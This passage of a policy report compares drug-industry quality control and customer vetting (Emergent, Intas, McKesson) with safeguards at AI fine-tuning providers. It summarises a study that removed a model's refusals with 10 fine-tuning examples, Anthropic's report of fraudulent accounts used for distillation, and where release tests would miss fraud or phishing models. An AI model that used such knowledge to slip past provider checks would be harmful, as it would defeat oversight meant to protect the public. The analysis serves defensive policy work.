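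Johnson & Johnson told Emergent about the foreign virus on 16 March, but Emergent did not tell AstraZeneca or HHS until 26 March. On 3 April the government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the plant, and on 11 April production of AstraZeneca's vaccine ended for good. Production of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine stopped on 16 April, but accounts differ on who stopped it. The 2021 House memo attributes the decision to FDA and the 2022 report attributes it to HHS, while Emergent described the shutdown as voluntary. Given this disagreement, it was probably also unclear in 2020 whose job it was to make that decision.

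### The doses lost

The contaminated batch received most of the publicity but made up only about 3% of the doses eventually lost. In August 2022, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) put the total loss at 525 million doses.

| Vaccine | When Emergent made it | Doses lost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson | Before the April 2021 halt | 195 million | Aborted or rejected |
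| AstraZeneca | Before the April 2021 halt | 45.6 million | Aborted or rejected |
| AstraZeneca | Before the April 2021 halt | 60 million | Expired in quarantine |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 2021 to February 2022 | 90 million | Aborted or rejected |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 2021 to February 2022 | 135 million | Rejected by August 2022 |

Contamination by ordinary microbes caused many of the early losses. Emergent aborted or rejected seven AstraZeneca batches for this reason in October and November 2020 alone, and AstraZeneca's own team partly blamed poor cleaning. About 180 million doses made before the halt still passed further tests, and FDA allowed their release.

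The last two rows are the most discouraging because the extra supervision did not fix production. Before the restart, Emergent had promised new training, repairs, round-the-clock oversight by Johnson & Johnson, and outside experts to certify each batch. FDA still had five concerns in July 2021 but did not object to a restart. Emergent made 15 batches over the next six months, and none were usable. The checks on finished batches worked, since none of this material reached patients.

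### Finding faults and acting on them

An audit prevents harm only if it finds the fault and someone then acts. If *d* is the share of serious faults that an audit finds and *a* is the share of those that someone fixes in time, the audit prevents harm from a share *d* × *a* of serious faults. If an audit finds 90% of them and the company fixes 10% of those in time, it prevents harm from 9%. The result is the same if the audit finds 10% and the company fixes 90%. At Ranbaxy, *d* was low for years because the company falsified its records, and *a* was low inside the company even after its own consultants and executives had found the problems. At Emergent, *d* was already high, so another audit would have added very little.

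The decision to keep Emergent running has a fair defence. People were dying of Covid-19, few plants could make these vaccines at that scale, and stopping in 2020 would have risked the 180 million doses that FDA later released. Johnson & Johnson could also rely on its batch tests as a backstop, and they did catch the contaminated batch. The defence would be stronger if the customers or the government had decided in advance how much contamination they would accept before stopping production. The House documents describe repeated promises to fix the faults but no such limit.

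AI companies are likely to face the same pressure in a milder form. A provider that finds weak controls at a data vendor a week before a training run will be tempted to accept a plan for improvement and go ahead with the run. It could agree with the vendor in advance on which findings would stop deliveries, name the person who decides whether to stop them, and refuse to pay for rejected data. To detect false records like Ranbaxy's, it would also need access to the vendor's raw logs and a safe way for the vendor's staff to report falsification.

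## Intas and the cisplatin shortage: what drug quality control costs

Emergent's plant kept running partly because stopping it would have meant fewer vaccine doses. Intas Pharmaceuticals, an Indian maker of generic drugs, stopped production after an inspection found problems, and American hospitals ran short of two cancer drugs.

The drugs were cisplatin and carboplatin, cheap platinum compounds that doctors have used for more than 30 years against lung, bladder, ovarian, testicular and other cancers. KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics, and Now US Cancer Patients Can’t Get* reports that they treat up to 500,000 new US cancer cases a year. One Intas plant near Ahmedabad made more than half of the US supply of cisplatin, but its share of the carboplatin supply is less certain.

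### A truck full of torn records

FDA inspectors arrived at the Intas plant on 22 November 2022. About 150 metres away, they found a truck full of plastic bags waiting for clearance to leave the industrial zone. The bags held shredded documents and others that staff had torn up by hand, according to the inspection report (FDA, 2022). Employees said this waste, and similar waste inside the plant, came from just two days. The inspectors called the quality unit's lack of oversight a "cascade of failure".

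Staff helped the inspectors piece some of the scraps together. The scraps included printouts from laboratory balances showing that someone had weighed samples of the same batches several times within about 45 minutes. According to FDA's later warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), an analyst who had done this with the antidepressant amitriptyline admitted not reporting all the results. An analyst had also poured acid into a bin of balance slips. A colleague told laboratory managers about this on 22 November, but Intas did not start investigating until six days later.

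The records that Intas kept were unreliable too. Sterile plants monitor cleanliness by collecting microbes from the air, surfaces and workers' gloves, growing them on plates and counting the colonies. On a plate from a carboplatin batch, an analyst broke the company's own procedure by counting two merged colonies as one. The colonies turned out to be different species. Intas had recorded no result above its limits in its cleanest areas from January 2020 until the inspection.

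Analysts also adjusted how software measured the peaks on test charts. In one stability test, the software's original figure for an impurity would have required an investigation. The adjusted figure did not, and Intas used it to support a longer shelf life.

With records like these, Intas could not show that its cisplatin was safe, though nothing here shows that it was harmful. Outsiders cannot tell which findings concerned cisplatin because FDA blacked out most drug names in the public documents.

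### The plant stops

Intas shut the plant voluntarily, and FDA published the inspection report in January 2023, according to the medical news site MDedge. Premier, which arranges drug purchases for more than 4,400 hospitals and health systems, realized in December that the shutdown threatened the cisplatin supply. FDA announced a shortage on 10 February. Premier told MDedge that no cisplatin maker had a plan for such an event. In 2020, Congress had given FDA the power to require these plans, but the agency had not yet put the necessary guidance in place.

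Carboplatin ran short in April, probably in part because hospitals used it to replace cisplatin. Power cuts and strikes in South Africa, which supplies up to 75% of the world's platinum, also contributed to the shortages, according to CIDRAP's *Life-threatening cancer drug shortages are result of a cascade of troubles*.

On 2 June, FDA (2023) told Intas that it had put the plant on an import alert, but exempted 25 products that patients needed and that might run short. The exempted products included cisplatin, carboplatin and amitriptyline, the drug whose test results the analyst had withheld.

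The exemption required an independent reviewer to examine the records and test data for every exempted batch and certify it, but Intas could release a batch up to 45 days before the certification was complete. An outside laboratory had to repeat the tests in triplicate for batches already in warehouses.

FDA evidently judged that going without these drugs was more dangerous than using batches from a plant it did not trust. A fine-tuning provider will rarely face such a hard choice, because a customer can usually keep using an older model while the provider checks the new one.

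*Accord Healthcare resumes production of cancer drug cisplatin amid shortages* (Satija, 2023) reports that Intas's American subsidiary restarted cisplatin production that November. FDA had meanwhile allowed imports from Qilu, a Chinese company. The agency declared the shortage over at the end of June 2024. *FDA warning letters address CGMP, clinical study plan failures* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes a second warning letter to Intas, for manipulating counts of particles and defects at another site in Ahmedabad.

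### What happened to patients

In late May 2023 the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, surveyed 27 of its members. NCCN's *Carboplatin & Cisplatin Shortage Survey Results* (2023) found that 93% were short of carboplatin and 70% were short of cisplatin. But all 19 centres that answered a question about current cisplatin patients could still treat every one of them as planned, and 16 of 25 could do the same for carboplatin patients.

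The shares had fallen to 72% and 59% by the autumn, according to The ASCO Post's *Chemotherapy Shortages Ongoing, According to New Survey*, and to 11% and 7% by June 2024, according to AJMC (2024). The recovery did not last for carboplatin. In a more recent NCCN survey covered by epocrates, 71% of centres were short of carboplatin and 16% were short of cisplatin.

Reibel, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied 11,797 adults with advanced cancers who began treatment during the first year of the shortage or the year before. Raeke (2024) summarizes the results in *Generic platinum chemotherapy shortages did not increase deaths*. Use of the two drugs fell by 2.7% over the year and by 15.1% at the worst point, in June 2023. That meant 137 fewer patients in the study received them than expected, or about 1,000 nationwide. Death rates did not rise over a median follow-up of 7.6 months. The researchers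 thought effective alternative drugs probably explained this.

The result is reassuring about the average patient, but the study could have missed serious harm to the 137 who went without the drug. If missing it had raised each one's chance of dying during the follow-up by 20 percentage points, there would have been about 27 extra deaths among more than 5,000 patients. A study of this size probably could not distinguish that increase, roughly half a percentage point, from chance. The study also left out patients with curable cancers, who got priority for the scarce drugs but had the most to lose without them. It did not measure the side effects or the cost of the alternatives.

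### The costs by type

Drug companies also pay for quality control when nothing goes wrong. The annual fees below come from *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The other figures come from FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), a government task force report.

| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Expanding or modernizing a plant | Can exceed $100 million and take a year or more |
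| Preparing an application for a simple generic drug | $1 million to $5 million, 3 to 5 years |
| Upgrading a sterile production line for all markets | About 7 years |
| Annual FDA fee, foreign plant making finished generics | $245,033 |
| Annual FDA fee, foreign contract plant | $70,208 |
| Annual FDA fee, large generic company | $1,927,291 |
| Hospital labour spent on shortages | $359 million a year |
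| Substitutes for drugs in shortage | $200 million a year |

Adding these up would not give the price of quality control. A company that spends $100 million on a compliant plant also gets a newer and perhaps larger one. Testing and staff are similarly hard to price, because a careful company would do much of this work without any rule.

FDA's fees are small for a busy plant. A foreign plant that makes 10 million injections a year pays about 2.5 cents per injection, while the injectable drugs in FDA's shortage study had a median price of $11.05 before they ran short. The fee is much higher per injection for small producers, at $2.45 for a plant that makes only 100,000 a year. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s GDUFA IV commitment letter supports onshoring of generic drug manufacturing* reports that FDA wants to raise the surcharge on foreign plants from $15,000 to $25,000. That would add a tenth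 of a cent per injection at the larger plant. Industry negotiators warned that companies might leave the American market, according to RAPS's *GDUFA IV commitment letter outlines key changes to program*.

Customer audits take up staff time. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a contract plant has 30 customers and each audits it for three days every two years. The plant then hosts auditors for 45 days a year, not counting government inspections, and many of the auditors will ask for the same documents. The burden grows with the number of customers, so a fine-tuning provider with thousands of customers could not host an audit for each.

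Waiting for test results is fairly cheap. If a company holds a $1 million batch for 30 days and pays 10% a year for its capital, the delay costs about $8,200, or less than 1% of the batch's value.

Getting permission to change a process can take far longer. The seven-year estimate for a sterile line comes from an engineering society, which found that national regulators review the same change one after another. The company normally has to run its old and new operations side by side until the last regulator approves. Rules that protect quality can therefore discourage a company from replacing worn equipment. An AI provider would have the same problem if it needed every customer's approval before fixing its training software.

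FDA thinks the two hospital estimates, which total $559 million a year, are too low because they leave out overtime, postponed procedures and harm to patients. How much of this cost to blame on quality control is also debatable. FDA's economists examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 and found that 62% did so after manufacturing or quality problems. Some of those problems were contamination or broken production lines, which would have interrupted a responsible company's supply under any rules. At Intas, the inspection itself led to the shutdown. Without it, Intas would probably have kept supplying cisplatin, regardless of the drug's quality.

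### Why buyers don't pay for quality

Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug centre during the heparin crisis, and the economist Marta Wosińska argued in 2013 that the market gives makers of generic injections too little reason to invest in quality. A hospital can't tell from a vial how well the factory that made it is run, so if two vials appear identical, it buys the cheaper one. A company that spends more on maintenance can't charge more for its drug, so it has a reason to spend as little as it can get away with.

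Suppose better equipment adds 50 cents to the cost of a vial and cuts the yearly chance of a shutdown from 10% to 2%. For each vial that a shutdown keeps from being made, patients, hospitals and insurers lose $20 and the maker loses $3 of profit. On average, the equipment then saves patients, hospitals and insurers 0.08 × $20 = $1.60 per vial and saves the maker 0.08 × $3 = $0.24. The equipment is worth well over 50 cents per vial to society as a whole, but the maker would lose money by buying it.

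Letting hospitals see the difference might not be enough. The Hamilton Project (2023), a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, points out that hospitals do not bear the full cost of a shortage. If the hospital in this example bears only $2 of the $20, it will pay at most 16 cents more for the safer vial. Adding the maker's own 24 cents gives 40 cents, which still doesn't cover the equipment.

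FDA's data fit this argument reasonably well. Revenue for 86 of the 163 drugs fell by an average of 12.9% a year before the shortage, compared with 3.3% for similar drugs that did not run short. Their prices fell by 2.5% a year, while prices of the similar drugs rose by 2.9%. This doesn't prove that the makers cut spending on quality, since a company might stop making an unprofitable drug or use the production line for a better-selling one.

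Prices rarely rose enough to end a shortage, either. Only 18% of the drugs had a price increase of at least 50% that lasted six months. Some contracts let a hospital purchasing group end the contract if a competitor offers a lower price, and penalties for failing to deliver are generally weak. In *The economics of generic drug shortages*, Wosińska and Conti attribute the problem both to regulations and contracts that stop prices from adjusting and to buyers' inability to see a drug's quality.

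Stricter inspection alone does not solve this. *The evolution of supply and demand in markets for generic drugs* finds that FDA's growing oversight has raised manufacturers' costs. Legal scholars Lisa Ouellette and Daniel Hemel describe a "trilemma" of cost, supply and quality, according to Medical Xpress (2023). If FDA demands better quality and buyers refuse to pay more, some manufacturers will leave the market. If FDA then exempts scarce drugs, as it did for Intas, a company with a large share of an essential drug has less to fear from a bad inspection.

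### Ratings, shared audits and spare supply

FDA's task force proposed rating each factory's quality system. GMP compliance is only a minimum, and a rating would show how far a factory exceeds it. Buyers could then pay the best factories more for their drugs or guarantee to buy a set amount. Woodcock and Wosińska had suggested publishing quality measures like restaurant grades. They accepted that the market would decide how much buyers paid for quality, according to GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs*.

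Rating factories on quality is hard. FDA's inspectors look for violations, so their reports don't measure how good a compliant factory is, and the agency admits that it is hard to find measures that predict a shutdown. Hospitals also often don't know which factory made a drug, because companies treat this as a trade secret. A factory can also falsify its figures. Intas recorded nearly three years without a result above the limits in its cleanest areas, and it would have scored well on a rating based on those records. AI customers who compare providers by their published safety scores should also worry about falsification, unless someone independent runs the tests.

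Shared audits, which the EU already allows for suppliers of active ingredients, would reduce the number of visits, but fewer auditors would look for faults. If five auditors each have an independent 30% chance of finding a certain fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, compared with 30% for a single shared auditor.

In practice, auditors who follow similar checklists tend to miss the same things, so the real loss is smaller. The customers could also spend part of the savings on a longer visit by more expert auditors. Sharing audits seems most useful where they would otherwise be short and repetitive, as long as the customers, not the factory, choose the auditor.

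Brookings' *Drug shortages: A guide to policy solutions* describes ways to limit the damage from a shutdown, including second suppliers, spare production capacity and larger stocks. All of these cost money. Drug factories typically run at over 80% of capacity, and stored drugs eventually expire. Spare supply makes it easier to close a bad factory, though it doesn't improve the factory itself. Emergent's customers might have acted sooner on their audit findings if another plant could have made the vaccines.

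### How much harm the rules prevent

The evidence on how many lives drug quality control saves is weak, and the best of it comes from disasters. Diethylene glycol killed children where manufacturers skipped a required test, and tests at Emergent kept a contaminated vaccine away from patients. These cases show that particular checks can save lives, but not how many lives the whole system saves in an ordinary year. Measuring that would require comparing similar factories with and without the rules, which no regulator is likely to allow. Comparing countries is not much better, because countries with strict drug rules also tend to have better hospitals and richer patients.

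Violations are common even where the rules are strict. Scientific American cites testimony that companies with a recent FDA warning letter fill a quarter of all American prescriptions. It also reports that FDA inspected only about 3% of the Indian sites that supplied the United States in 2022. By comparison, few people are known to have been harmed. Most violations may do no harm, but doctors would also rarely trace the effects of a weak tablet or a slow-acting carcinogen back to a factory.

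If preventing a death is worth $10 million, quality control would have to prevent roughly 56 deaths a year to make up for the $559 million that shortages cost hospitals. This calculation overstates the cost of quality control by blaming it for every shortage, but it also leaves out spending on testing, staff and plants, as well as the harm to patients who go without a drug. Quality control would justify the hospitals' costs if it prevented a disaster like the Panama poisoning, which killed at least 78 people, every year, but not if it prevented one every ten years.

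## McKesson's opioid orders and AI account checks: how customers are vetted

The rules on glycerin and heparin protect patients from bad medicine, but a properly made opioid painkiller can still kill people if the seller sends it to the wrong buyer. The law therefore makes sellers of often-misused drugs check the buyer as well as the product. A fine-tuning provider has a similar problem with a customer who wants a model for fraud, since that model does harm when it works as ordered.

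### The duty to check buyers

American wholesalers of controlled drugs, such as the opioids oxycodone and hydrocodone, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under 21 CFR 1301.74, a wholesaler that does not know whether a buyer is registered must inquire in good faith before selling. It must also run a system that detects suspicious orders, and report those orders to the DEA when it discovers them. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

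Many wholesalers set thresholds, which are monthly limits on how much of a drug each pharmacy can buy. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* lets each company decide whether to set thresholds and how high.

Under the European Union's guidelines on good distribution practice, a wholesaler may supply only other authorised wholesalers and those entitled to supply the public, such as pharmacies. It can ask for a copy of the customer's licence or look it up on a regulator's website, and it may repeat the check periodically. It should also monitor sales of narcotics and other dangerous substances, investigate unusual patterns and report them where necessary. The European Commission's *Good Distribution Practice for Medicinal Products for Human Use* (2014) recommends looking for unusually repetitive orders, sudden increases and unusually low prices.

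A fine-tuning provider could copy the monitoring more easily than the licence check. A pharmacy has to pass a regulator's examination before placing its first order, but an insurer needs no licence to fine-tune a model, so the provider has to do its own checking.

### McKesson's first thresholds

McKesson is an American wholesaler that delivers about a third of all medicines in North America, according to *Following the Pills* (Fry, 2017). DEA officials met the company in September 2005 to warn it about illegal internet pharmacies. Four months later, they met the company again to discuss the more than 2 million doses of hydrocodone it had shipped to six suspected internet pharmacies in 12 days. *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a report by the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, describes both meetings.

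In 2007 McKesson set a threshold of 8,000 doses a month for each of four drugs at every pharmacy. If a pharmacy went over, staff reviewed its past purchases. If they still had doubts, they had to visit and interview the owner, and a vice president handled the cases that remained unclear. But the policy did not require staff to stop the order in the meantime. Between May and November 2007, McKesson shipped about 2 million doses of hydrocodone, about 36 times the threshold, to Sav-Rite No. 1, a West Virginia pharmacy that McKesson's staff had already flagged.

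In May 2008 McKesson, without admitting wrongdoing, paid $13.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders. Its new monitoring programme automatically blocked any order that took a pharmacy over its threshold, and the pharmacy could not buy more drugs of that type until the next month. McKesson also agreed to report suspicious orders to DEA headquarters.

### Sixteen reports in five years

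From June 2008 to May 2013, McKesson's distribution centre in Aurora, Colorado, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 as suspicious, according to DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (2017). All 16 came from one pharmacy that McKesson had already dropped.

Another Colorado customer, Platte Valley Family Pharmacy, increased its orders of one strength of oxycodone by 1,469% between 2008 and 2011, and McKesson reported none of them. Fry notes that the manager, Jeffrey Clawson, had previously run a pharmacy that was part of the investigation behind the 2008 settlement. He later received a 15-year prison sentence for his role in an oxycodone ring. The warning signs were Clawson's history and his orders. A stricter identity check would not have helped, because McKesson knew who he was.

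The number is low partly because McKesson chose to report customers it had decided to drop, rather than individual orders. In West Virginia, it blocked 1,934 orders for hydrocodone and oxycodone between May 2008 and July 2013 and reported none of them. McKesson told the House committee that some local DEA offices had asked it to stop sending its earlier reports of large orders because they were overwhelming the offices' fax machines. It also said DEA did not appear to have objected to the new approach, a claim the committee could not verify. In December 2007, DEA had written to all distributors that they must report suspicious orders when they discovered them.

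McKesson's reading of the rule was hard to defend, but the fax machines were a real problem. Investigators get too much to read if a wholesaler reports every large order, and they find out too late if it waits to report until it has dropped the customer.

The DEA inspected McKesson's Aurora centre in March 2013. Between June and November, the centre reported 2,447 suspicious orders and stopped supplying about 20 pharmacies. Many of the orders were months or years old, so McKesson already had much of the evidence before the inspection.

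### How the thresholds rose

The government alleged that the Aurora centre raised thresholds when pharmacies asked, and sometimes raised them in advance when it saw a pharmacy approaching its limit. It also allegedly set some thresholds so high that pharmacies would never reach them. The reasons on file for increases included the Fourth of July and the closure of a nearby pharmacy years earlier.

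A threshold based on a customer's recent orders can miss large increases. Suppose a pharmacy buys 5,000 pills a month and increases its order by 10% every month, while the wholesaler keeps resetting the threshold to 20% above the latest order. No order exceeds the threshold, yet after two years the pharmacy is buying about 49,000 pills a month.

Investigators believed that McKesson used its threshold reviews as a sales tool. McKesson denies this. It told Fry that only regulatory staff could raise a threshold, that their pay never depended on sales of controlled drugs, and that it left commonly abused drugs out of its sales targets. If so, personal commissions do not explain what happened in Aurora. But the company still had a reason to raise thresholds, because a pharmacy that could not get its painkillers might take all its business to a competitor. Fortune estimated that oxycodone and hydrocodone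 products brought in only about 1.5% of McKesson's revenue, so the pharmacy's other orders may have mattered more.

To limit the influence of sales incentives on compliance, DEA's *Compliance Addendum*, part of the 2017 settlement, barred McKesson's sales staff from making final decisions on thresholds and from deciding the pay, promotion or dismissal of compliance staff. It also banned paying compliance staff according to sales of controlled drugs, but they could still receive bonuses based on the company's overall results, which included those sales.

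Other wholesalers had similar difficulties. Cardinal Health agreed in 2012 to have two people approve large threshold increases for its bigger customers, but the earliest written policy the House committee could find with this requirement dated from 2016. McKesson, like Emergent, had found faults in its own programme without fixing them. Its audit committee found "serious deficiencies" within months of the 2008 settlement, including customers with no threshold at all, according to HealthExec's *McKesson sued for lax opioid oversight*.

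A fine-tuning provider has the same conflict of interest if the sales team can overrule the staff who review accounts. AI companies commonly raise a customer's usage limits as the customer spends more. These limits mostly manage capacity and credit risk, but a provider that also relied on them to detect misuse would repeat the mistake in Aurora.

### The 2017 penalty

In January 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million, a record for a drug wholesaler but only about seven hours of McKesson's revenue. The company acknowledged in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* that at various times since 2009 it had failed to identify or report orders it should have detected as suspicious.

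The other terms probably had more effect on how McKesson operated. Under DEA's *Administrative Memorandum of Agreement*, the Aurora centre could not distribute controlled drugs for three years. Centres in Michigan and Ohio were suspended for two years each, one after the other, with exceptions for certain customers. A centre in Florida could not distribute one opioid for a year, with similar exceptions. McKesson also had to report suspicious orders daily and pay for an independent monitor.

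McKesson filed no suspicious-order reports for West Virginia pharmacies before August 2013, but it filed 2,603 in 2015. Its shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone to the state still rose, from 26 million doses in 2012 to 41 million in 2015. The increase does not prove that the new checks failed, because McKesson may have taken customers from other wholesalers, but the number of reports is clearly a poor measure of whether the checks work.

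The courts took much longer to settle what the duty required. In 2022 a federal judge in West Virginia found that McKesson and two other wholesalers had complied, holding that a wholesaler only needed to identify pharmacies that were feeding the illegal market. An appeals court reversed that finding in October 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Regulatory Oversight reports that the appeals court rejected the judge's limit on the duty, and also held that evidence of automatic threshold increases was relevant to whether the wholesalers had broken the law.

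The House committee also found that when one wholesaler dropped a suspect pharmacy, another often took it on, a problem no single wholesaler can fix. As part of a national settlement in 2022, McKesson and its two main competitors agreed to fund a clearinghouse that will collect and analyze data from all three. Without a similar clearinghouse for AI providers, a customer whom one provider bans for trying to train a malware model can open an account with another.

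### What AI companies check

AI companies have mostly started by checking customers' identity. In 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organizations that use its models through their own software. Someone from the organization submits a government-issued ID from a country OpenAI supports, and the organization can then use certain advanced models and features. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days.

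A request to find a flaw in a piece of software may come from the person who has to repair it or from someone who wants to break in. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets security workers verify their identity and lets companies request access for a whole team, so that OpenAI's models are less likely to block legitimate defensive work. Users must still follow OpenAI's rules against misuse.

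Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also restricts access by ownership. Since September 2025 it has refused service to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. In 2026 Anthropic also began asking some users for a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.

| Check | What the company examines | When | What follows |
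|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, organization verification | One person's government ID | Before use of certain models and features | Access to those models and features |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | A person's identity or a company's request | When a user wants fewer blocks on security work | Fewer blocks, with the same ban on misuse |
| Anthropic, ownership limit | Who owns more than half of the customer | As a condition of service | Refusal if the owners are in an unsupported country |
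| Anthropic, identity check | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie | For some capabilities, or after an integrity check | Access to the capability or continued use |

Few of these rules are specific to fine-tuning. When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model in May 2025, it limited the service to verified organizations. Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker with a waiting list in October 2025 and dropped the list that December. OpenAI's later decision to close fine-tuning to new customers is the least selective check, since it turns away insurers as well as fraudsters but does nothing about a bad customer who already has an account.

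An ID shows who is responsible for an account but is little evidence of what that person intends. A fraudster may have a valid passport, just as Clawson had a pharmacy. Verification still has some value because it makes a ban harder to evade and gives investigators a name.

Monitoring orders is also harder for a fine-tuning provider than for a drug wholesaler. An oxycodone ring needs many pills, so its orders eventually stand out. Qi and colleagues needed only 10 training examples to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and a job that small looks like a beginner's trial run. A limit on job size would catch almost nobody. A change in pattern may be more informative, for example if a customer who has only trained models on claims letters uploads a file about chemical synthesis. The provider would then have to look at the data and test the finished model.

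### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and the companies used the answers to train their own models, in a technique called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so these customers should not have had access.

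Account checks had thus failed thousands of times against well-funded organizations. Monitoring worked better, though it caught the campaigns late. Anthropic identified them from its own records and, in some cases, from information other companies shared. It detected MiniMax's campaign while still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

The numbers need some care because they come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and has argued for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. They also leave out the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic turned away and those it never found, so nobody can calculate a detection rate (the share of harmful cases that a check correctly flags). Anthropic published the report before it introduced photo ID checks, so the case does not show how well those checks work.

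Copying a model also gives the provider more chances to notice than fine-tuning one for fraud does. A company that wants to copy Claude needs an enormous number of answers, while a fraudster may need only one training job. If account checks can miss thousands of accounts used for copying, a provider should not count on them to stop a single fraudster's account.

### The case against strict vetting

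Strict vetting mostly burdens honest customers because they far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a provider has 50,000 customers, of whom 50 intend harm. Its check flags 80% of the harmful customers and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones (its false positive rate). It will flag 40 harmful customers and 999 honest ones. If staff spend two hours reviewing each, the reviews will take about 2,080 hours, a year's work for one person. Refusing all 1,039 without review would save that labour but turn away about 25 honest customers for every harmful one.

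Privacy is also a serious objection. A company that collects passports has to store them or pay someone else to, and thieves want them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside customer-service company may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Monitoring fine-tuning data also threatens privacy, since the insurer's letters may describe policyholders' illnesses and debts. If the AI provider's staff read every file, more people would see that information, which is a reason to have software do the first review.

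Small firms and independent researchers have the most trouble with checks designed for large companies. A corporation can supply registration papers and a contact in its legal department, but a student or a two-person start-up may have neither. A freelancer who sets up accounts for several clients could run into OpenAI's limit of one organization per ID every 90 days. Safety researchers also have difficulty because their work, like that of Qi and colleagues, can look exactly like misuse. A provider that banned every such account would lose one way of learning about its own weaknesses.

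The stricter opioid controls have brought similar complaints. A public comment sent to the California State Board of Pharmacy argues that thresholds under the wholesalers' settlement are harming the supply of controlled drugs, including buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction. According to the comment, wholesalers must keep each threshold secret, and a pharmacy that exceeds it can lose access to all controlled drugs. Secrecy makes it harder for a dishonest pharmacy to order just below its limit, but it also prevents honest pharmacies from planning around theirs. The comment is one critic's view and does not measure how many patients went without treatment.

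An automated ID check can take minutes, but a manual review of a company's ownership or research plans may take days or weeks. Rather than wait, a start-up with a product to launch may go to a less careful provider or fine-tune an open-weight model on its own hardware, where nobody vets it. A fraudster can do the same, so strict vetting at one provider protects that provider's own models more than it protects the public.

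These drawbacks are a reason to match the check to what the customer requests. For the insurer, the provider could start with a basic check of its identity and who pays, while a customer who asks for a model with fewer refusals would have to explain why and wait for a person to review the request. The provider should also let refused customers appeal to someone outside the sales team, and record the reason for each exception so that an auditor can later tell a justified exception from one like the Fourth of July increase.

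## Release tests for fine-tuned models at OpenAI, Microsoft and open-weight training services

OpenAI and Microsoft test each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it, much as a drug maker tests a batch before release, because a provider can't tell how a model will behave by checking the account that ordered it. Thinking Machines Lab largely leaves the release decision to customers of its Tinker service.

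### OpenAI's 13 categories

When a fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harmful output, including hate, threats, violence, sexual content, self-harm, propaganda and instructions for illicit acts. OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. The customer can then add training examples aimed at those categories and try again.

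The categories fit some customers badly. OpenAI's definition of violence covers content that depicts physical injury, and the insurer's letters are full of car accidents and broken bones. A model trained on them might mention injuries more readily than the original did. Whether it failed would depend on the test requests and how strictly OpenAI grades the answers. But none of the 13 categories clearly covers false reasons for rejecting valid claims. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations too, and the insurer could include a test for this.

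### Microsoft's two gates

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check on the data before training and another on the model before deployment. The page is undated and covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so Microsoft may have since changed the procedure.

At the first gate, software searches the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds material above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails. At the second gate, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and measures how often the model produces harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model. In its general safety evaluations, Microsoft has one AI model write hostile requests and another grade the answers, and the second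 gate may work similarly.

The first gate would probably let through training data like Qi and colleagues' 10 innocuous examples, but the second might catch the resulting model. Both gates are less useful against harms outside the four categories, such as fraud and malware. A model trained to write convincing phishing emails could pass both.

Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have set up different content filters for their own applications. This resembles the drug rule that stops a production manager from loosening a test to pass a batch. Within a customer's organization, Microsoft lets some users train models but allows only those with an owner's role to deploy them. This is a little like giving the release decision to a quality unit, although the owner doesn't have to run any tests first.

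Microsoft keeps only the result, whether a model is deployable, and does not store the training data for the evaluation, which protects the privacy of the insurer's policyholders. But without the scores, nobody can later find out whether a model passed comfortably or barely, or whether a customer's models are getting worse. FDA needed the old charts to show that Huahai had overlooked a peak. Scores by category would reveal almost nothing about policyholders, so Microsoft could keep those without keeping the letters.

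Customers can also obtain partly trained copies of a model. When a customer pauses a job, Microsoft creates a copy that the customer can deploy after a safety evaluation. OpenAI saves usable copies from the last three passes through the data, but its guide does not specify whether each one gets its own test.

### Thresholds and test sizes

Neither company's guide gives the thresholds, the number of test requests, the false positive rate or the detection rate. Without these, a customer can't tell how much a pass or a fail means.

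Suppose a provider sends a model 100 requests in each category and blocks it if more than five answers in any category are harmful. Because the requests are a sample, a fairly safe model will sometimes fail by chance and a worse one will sometimes pass. The table shows the chance that the provider blocks a model based on one category, for this test and for one ten times larger. All the numbers are hypothetical.

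| True rate of harmful answers | 100 requests, at most 5 failures | 1,000 requests, at most 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 38% | 46% |
| 8% | 82% | Over 99.9% |

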